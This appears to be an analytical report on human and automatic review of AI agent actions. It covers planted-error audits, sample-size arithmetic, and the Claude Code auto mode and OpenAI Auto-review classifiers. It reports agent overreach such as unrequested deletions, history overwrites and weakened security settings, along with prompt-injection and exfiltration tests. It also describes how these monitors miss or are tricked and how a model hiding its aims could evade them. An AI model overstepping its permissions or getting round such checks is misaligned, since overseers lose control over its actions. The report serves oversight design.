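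A test of reviewers also doesn't count the errors that never reach them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It therefore proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that neither automatic monitors nor people catch.

### What review times, override rates and queues can show

Companies can collect other measures without planting errors, but they are harder to interpret. Review time per item is useful mainly at the extremes, since nobody can read a 400-line change in five seconds. It may be of little use within the normal range. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants using the standard log spent 271 seconds on the errors they found and 252 on those they missed. With the new display, the times were 230 and 234 seconds.

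Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the work becomes more complex.

The override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers reject or change, can fall because the agent has improved or because reviewers have stopped paying attention. Planted errors help distinguish the two. If overrides fall while reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved.

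Queue age, the time drafts have been waiting, gives an early warning that reviewers may start to rush. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the company should slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A short queue can also mean that reviewers are approving drafts without reading them.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes dividing the total delay into the time until a monitor flags an action, the time until a person reviews the flag, and the time until someone fixes the problem. If the wait for review grows, the company needs more reviewers or fewer flags, and faster monitors won't help.

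AWS advises companies to check such figures periodically for signs of fatigue and to adjust which actions need approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting the same data amounts to workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to judge staff performance. Staff may then focus on meeting the measure. For example, if the shop required at least three minutes per draft, a worker could leave a draft open for that long without reading it.

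### Rotation and work kept for people

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and rotation between different tasks or between work with and without AI. Breaks may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but they can't restore knowledge she has lost by no longer doing the work. To address that loss, both they and Reid and colleagues recommend that people keep doing some of the work themselves.

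If the shop's worker needs 14 minutes to write a difficult reply and six to check a draft, writing one reply in ten by hand raises her time for ten replies only from 60 minutes to 68. The shop can also compare her replies with the agent's drafts for the same emails, though differences are not always errors, as the wide variation between doctors' replies showed.

Companies may neglect this practice just when they start to need it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that as automatic checking improves, people gain less from keeping up their own checking skills. Its evidence comes from ordinary automation in medicine and aviation, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish the same effect for the review of AI research.

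The evidence for rotation and unaided practice comes mostly from such older fields. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Reid and colleagues tested their proposals on people who review agents, so there is no good basis for saying how often to rotate staff or whether one reply in ten is enough unaided practice. A large company could test this by assigning some teams to regular unaided work and comparing their catch rates on planted errors with those of other teams after six months. At catch rates near 65%, it would need about 175 planted errors in each group to measure the difference to within ten percentage points.

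## When human approval can be relaxed or replaced

A company can measure how good its reviewers are by planting errors in drafts. Before it stops reviewing some kind of draft, it also needs to know how often the agent gets that kind wrong. It can find this out through an audit in which someone thoroughly checks a long run of those drafts and counts the errors. A month without complaints is not enough to establish the error rate.

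### How many clean drafts are enough

Suppose the online shop audits *k* drafts about delivery dates and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's true error rate is *q* and its errors are independent, the chance of *k* clean drafts in a row is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ᵏ = 0.05

For small error rates, the solution is about *q* = 3/*k*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean drafts, the agent could still be wrong 3% of the time, and after 300, it could still be wrong 1% of the time.

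In the earlier worked example, checking was no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate fell below about 0.85%. Lijo calculates that showing an agent has reached that point would take 352 checked drafts without a single error. At 15 minutes per draft, this would take 88 hours.

An agent that is accurate enough to pass will often fail the audit. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of 352 clean drafts in a row is only 17%, and even at 0.1% it is 70%. The shop can continue the audit after one error, but it would then need about 560 drafts in total to support the same claim. It should decide in advance how long it will continue, because extending the audit after every error until the total looks good makes a bad agent more likely to pass.

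The number of clean drafts needed also grows with the harm an error causes. If an escaped error lost the shop 60,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would be about 0.008%, and the shop would need about 36,000 clean drafts. Audits can justify dropping review where mistakes do fairly little harm, but they are close to useless for the actions people worry about most.

Review can be a waste when mistakes cost little. In Lijo's experiment with company filings, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. That would put its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs were fully independent, but they came from only 20 sets of filings, so the true limit is somewhat higher. At the costs he had set, review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show that the model was below that. He also compared this model plus a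 reviewer with a stronger model working alone. Neither let an error through, but the reviewed version cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### What undermines a clean record

The results from the 352 drafts apply only to the agent that wrote them. If the supplier replaces the model or the shop rewrites its procedure for late parcels, the new version may be better on average but worse at this shop's delivery dates. The shop can run the new version on the emails it has already audited and check only the answers that changed. This is much faster than a new audit, but it won't reveal mistakes on kinds of email that the old sample didn't include.

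A clean record on delivery dates is no evidence that the agent gets customs fees right either. If a fifth of the shop's drafts concern customs, the shop needs about 1,760 drafts to get 352 customs drafts to audit.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error. With a catch rate of 65%, as in the earlier example with planted errors, 352 clean drafts show only that the error rate is below about 1.3%. To show that it is below 0.85%, the shop would need about 540 clean drafts, or about 1,060 if its auditors caught one error in three, as the doctors in the simulation did. More audits won't reveal errors that leave no trace in the draft, so someone auditing a delivery date should check it with the carrier instead of reading the draft more slowly.

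### Relaxing one type of action at a time

Because the evidence applies to one kind of work, it makes sense to relax approval only for that kind. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes this approach at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Each change goes through automatic tests and separate automatic reviews for bugs and security. A classifier then sets a risk level, which determines how many people must approve the change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, lists the levels.

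| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automatic checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second classifier can ask for a person even where the level doesn't require one, and some parts of the code always need one.

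Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted about 20% more changes. This is also a before-and-after comparison by a company that sells the tool, and the models and the mix of changes may have shifted over the same months. The team is right to watch reverts and incidents. It treats them as a limit because, if they rise, it has only moved people's time from reviewing to repairing.

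Other companies use different rules to decide which changes need human approval. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Meta's system lets each team set its own risk rules for each directory of code. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a process in which an AI reviewer may approve low-risk changes, and the system labels them so that staff can review them afterward each week. Changes to the script that assigns risk levels count as high-risk, so an agent cannot loosen the rules for its own work without human approval.

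### Checking a sample afterwards

Once the shop stops approving drafts about delivery dates, it should keep checking a random sample of those it has sent. Let *f* be the share it samples and *s* the catch rate of those checks. Each error the agent makes has a chance of *f* × *s* of turning up, so the agent makes on average

1/(*f* *s*)

errors by the time the shop finds the first one. If the shop samples one draft in twenty and its checks catch everything, that is 20 errors. If the checks catch 65%, it is about 31.

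The agent's error rate cancels out of the formula because a worse agent reaches its twentieth error sooner. The manager therefore only has to decide whether the shop could tolerate twenty or thirty such mistakes. It could probably tolerate that many wrong delivery dates but certainly not that many deleted databases, so sampling can't replace approval for actions that could delete one.

If the shop samples 50 drafts a week, it would be reasonable to return to full review after two errors in a week, but not after one. An agent exactly at the 0.85% threshold would have two or more errors in the sample in about 7% of weeks, whereas an agent whose error rate had jumped to 5% would do so in 72%.

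### From a proposed action to a decision

Few companies will audit hundreds of examples of every action a coding agent can take. An automatic reviewer can also remove the prompts by checking each action in place of a person. In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Code's auto mode does this.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes deleting a batch of old branches from a shared server. Fixed rules apply first. They let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps the earlier text. Auto mode also suspends the developer's broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because a script can do almost anything. None of these rules covers the deletion, so it goes to a classifier.

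The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. In a test on 10,000 real actions, this stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The classifier therefore reasons at greater length about any action it flags, considering whether the action is of a forbidden kind, whether an exception applies and whether the developer asked for it. This second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.

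Adding the second stage also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. On the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

If the classifier allows the deletion, the command runs. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. The agent might then delete only branches it created, or ask the developer which ones she meant. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the developer decides. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

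### OpenAI's count of 10,000 actions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI added an option called Auto-review (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The agent can work freely inside the sandbox. When it tries to do something outside, such as contact a website, a second agent approves or denies the request based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect.

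Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

An approval rate of 99%, like the 97% among Claude Code's users, doesn't show how many of the approved actions were dangerous. In a separate OpenAI test on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings or deleting something irreversibly. Assuming all seven denials were correct, it would have missed fewer than one dangerous action in the 10,000 if it does as well on real actions, and seven if it catches only half of the dangerous ones. The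 published counts would be the same in both cases.

It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack. The figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

OpenAI reports that people and programs trying to trick Auto-review got it to approve commands it should have stopped, and the company does not expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. Auto-review also does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do the harm inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

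All three of the remaining prompts concern actions that Auto-review classified as dangerous, whereas at most seven of the 720 prompts would have done so under manual approval. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people should judge the remaining prompts better, although Yan's participants were no more suspicious after a model had removed their routine prompts.

### How automatic review became the default

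Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, but developers still had to choose it. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt suggesting they switch.

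Anthropic left auto mode optional on its Enterprise plan and for customers who reach Claude through its API or other companies' clouds, so that administrators could review the change. Enterprise sessions still started with manual approval in September, according to the product's manual, *Choose a permission mode*.

Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to a check made on 12 November for the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval remains the starting mode for non-interactive runs, for agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit, and for a configuration meant for American health data. A December copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms the change for recent versions of the terminal program and the extension for the code editor VS Code. Developers can still switch to manual approval at any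 time.

On 22 October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Anthropic notes that the announcement's data cover only Claude Code, so this change goes further than the evidence it had published. It says it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it gives no comparable figures for the apps, where mistakes may look different from a bad command.

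### Why the flagged sessions do not settle the question

Anthropic justified the August change mainly with the trial of 1,053 testers and the comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. A score of 0 meant an easily undone action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. A second score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

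The earlier figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode count sessions with harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work. If developers followed that advice, the manual sessions would have involved more live databases, and so more chances to damage one. The result could then favour auto mode even if both kinds of review were equally good.

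The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose that 10,000 sessions in each mode include 24 with serious unrequested harm, and that the systems flag all of these. If they flag 381 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged sessions involve serious harm. If they flag 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions run longer and contain more unusual activity, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. These totals are invented, since Anthropic does not say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

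Longer sessions could equally hide an advantage, because they give an agent more opportunities to do harm. Anthropic could have found out when it changed the default by randomly assigning half of new accounts to start in each mode and grading a random sample of all their sessions. It could still run this experiment in the apps.

### Testing one's own product

Nearly all the figures on automatic reviewers come from the companies that sell them, and each company chose its own test cases. OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% (100% minus its reported 17%) can't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used 52 real ones.

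To its credit, Anthropic published the unflattering 17% figure and paid two outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets of attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were built to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use may differ.

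The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to stop, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, though Anthropic presents the result as a success for auto mode. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that an automatic reviewer helps, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and Auto-review cut that by about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison between the companies may be out of date.

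Independent researchers can repeat some of this work because OpenAI has published Auto-review's code. A company can also run its own test by planting dangerous commands, as it would to test human reviewers.

### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

The agent and the classifier in auto mode are both Claude models, and Codex's reviewer is another Codex agent. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models acting as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. A reviewer that shares the agent's misconceptions would approve the actions it most needs to stop.

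Anthropic's account of the actions its classifier missed fits this worry. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server, which the request didn't mention. The agent had presumably interpreted the request just as broadly. Anthropic reports that rewording the classifier's instructions hasn't fixed this without doing more harm than good.

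Part of the remedy is to keep the agent's reasoning away from the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. This prevents the agent's justification for a deletion from influencing the decision, and text hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, including that material made the classifier worse at spotting overreach. But without it, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

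Trębacz and colleagues add that the two models have different jobs. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a barrier as one more obstacle to overcome, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. This separation helps with overeagerness, but not when both models lack the same knowledge. Rules that don't involve a model protect better in that case. At the self-driving company Nuro, engineers who use auto mode also use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands.

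Human reviewers don't fully solve the problem either. In the trial with 1,053 testers, people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer allowed.

### Approving code automatically

In September 2026, GitHub gave administrators the option of letting Copilot, its automatic reviewer, give approvals that count towards merging a pull request. According to GitHub, every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment doesn't affect merging unless an administrator turns approvals on. Administrators can do that for a whole organisation or a single project, and can limit the approvals to certain files. For example, a project could let Copilot approve changes to its documentation while people continue to approve changes to its payment code.

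When Anthropic introduced its own code reviewer, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". It reported that the share of its pull requests with substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. In *ai in the pr review loop*, part of a training course, Anthropic likewise tells customers to require approval from the person responsible for the code. By October, however, its own Claude Code team was merging low-risk changes that no second person had approved. Auto mode still stops the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved, unless the user overrides the rule.

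Both arrangements make sense as long as someone other than the agent decides which changes count as low-risk. If a project let Copilot approve changes to every file and required only one approval, no independent person would review its code.

### Who answers for an action nobody saw

A developer who approves a bad command has at least had the chance to read it. In auto mode, she may be responsible for a deletion that a classifier allowed without her seeing it, and the mode may already have been on when she opened the program. Anthropic warns in its manual that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", which leaves the remaining risk with her.

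Green objected that, under human oversight, vendors and agencies could blame a junior official for an algorithm's mistakes. Removing the approval step prevents this, but it doesn't by itself make a more suitable person responsible. The Claude Code team assigns responsibility with the rule "You land it, you own it". According to @IT, the author of a change and an engineer on weekly duty watch for problems after its release, and when something goes wrong, the team asks which layer of checks should have caught it.

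That works for developers who chose to submit the change and can undo it. It would be unfair to the shop's worker to keep sending the agent's replies under her name once she no longer reads them. The manager who relaxed the rule should answer for those replies, and the system's log should record who relaxed it, when, and on what evidence.

### What companies still leave to people

Anthropic advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and states in its manual that auto mode is no substitute for review of sensitive operations. The customers it chose as success stories do much the same. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed enthusiastic engineers at three companies. She reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding,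 but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he switches auto mode off and reads each review before it goes out.

An engineering manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, because he doesn't like Claude acting for him when he communicates with other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and says he is ultimately "still responsible for what happens."

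These are only a few satisfied customers, and their habits don't prove that manual review catches more in those situations. But two of the three still require approval for messages to other people, which are most of what the shop's agent produces. If the shop followed their example, the agent would look up parcels and draft replies without asking, but a person would still approve refunds and anything a customer will read, at least until an audit justified sending the simplest replies without approval.
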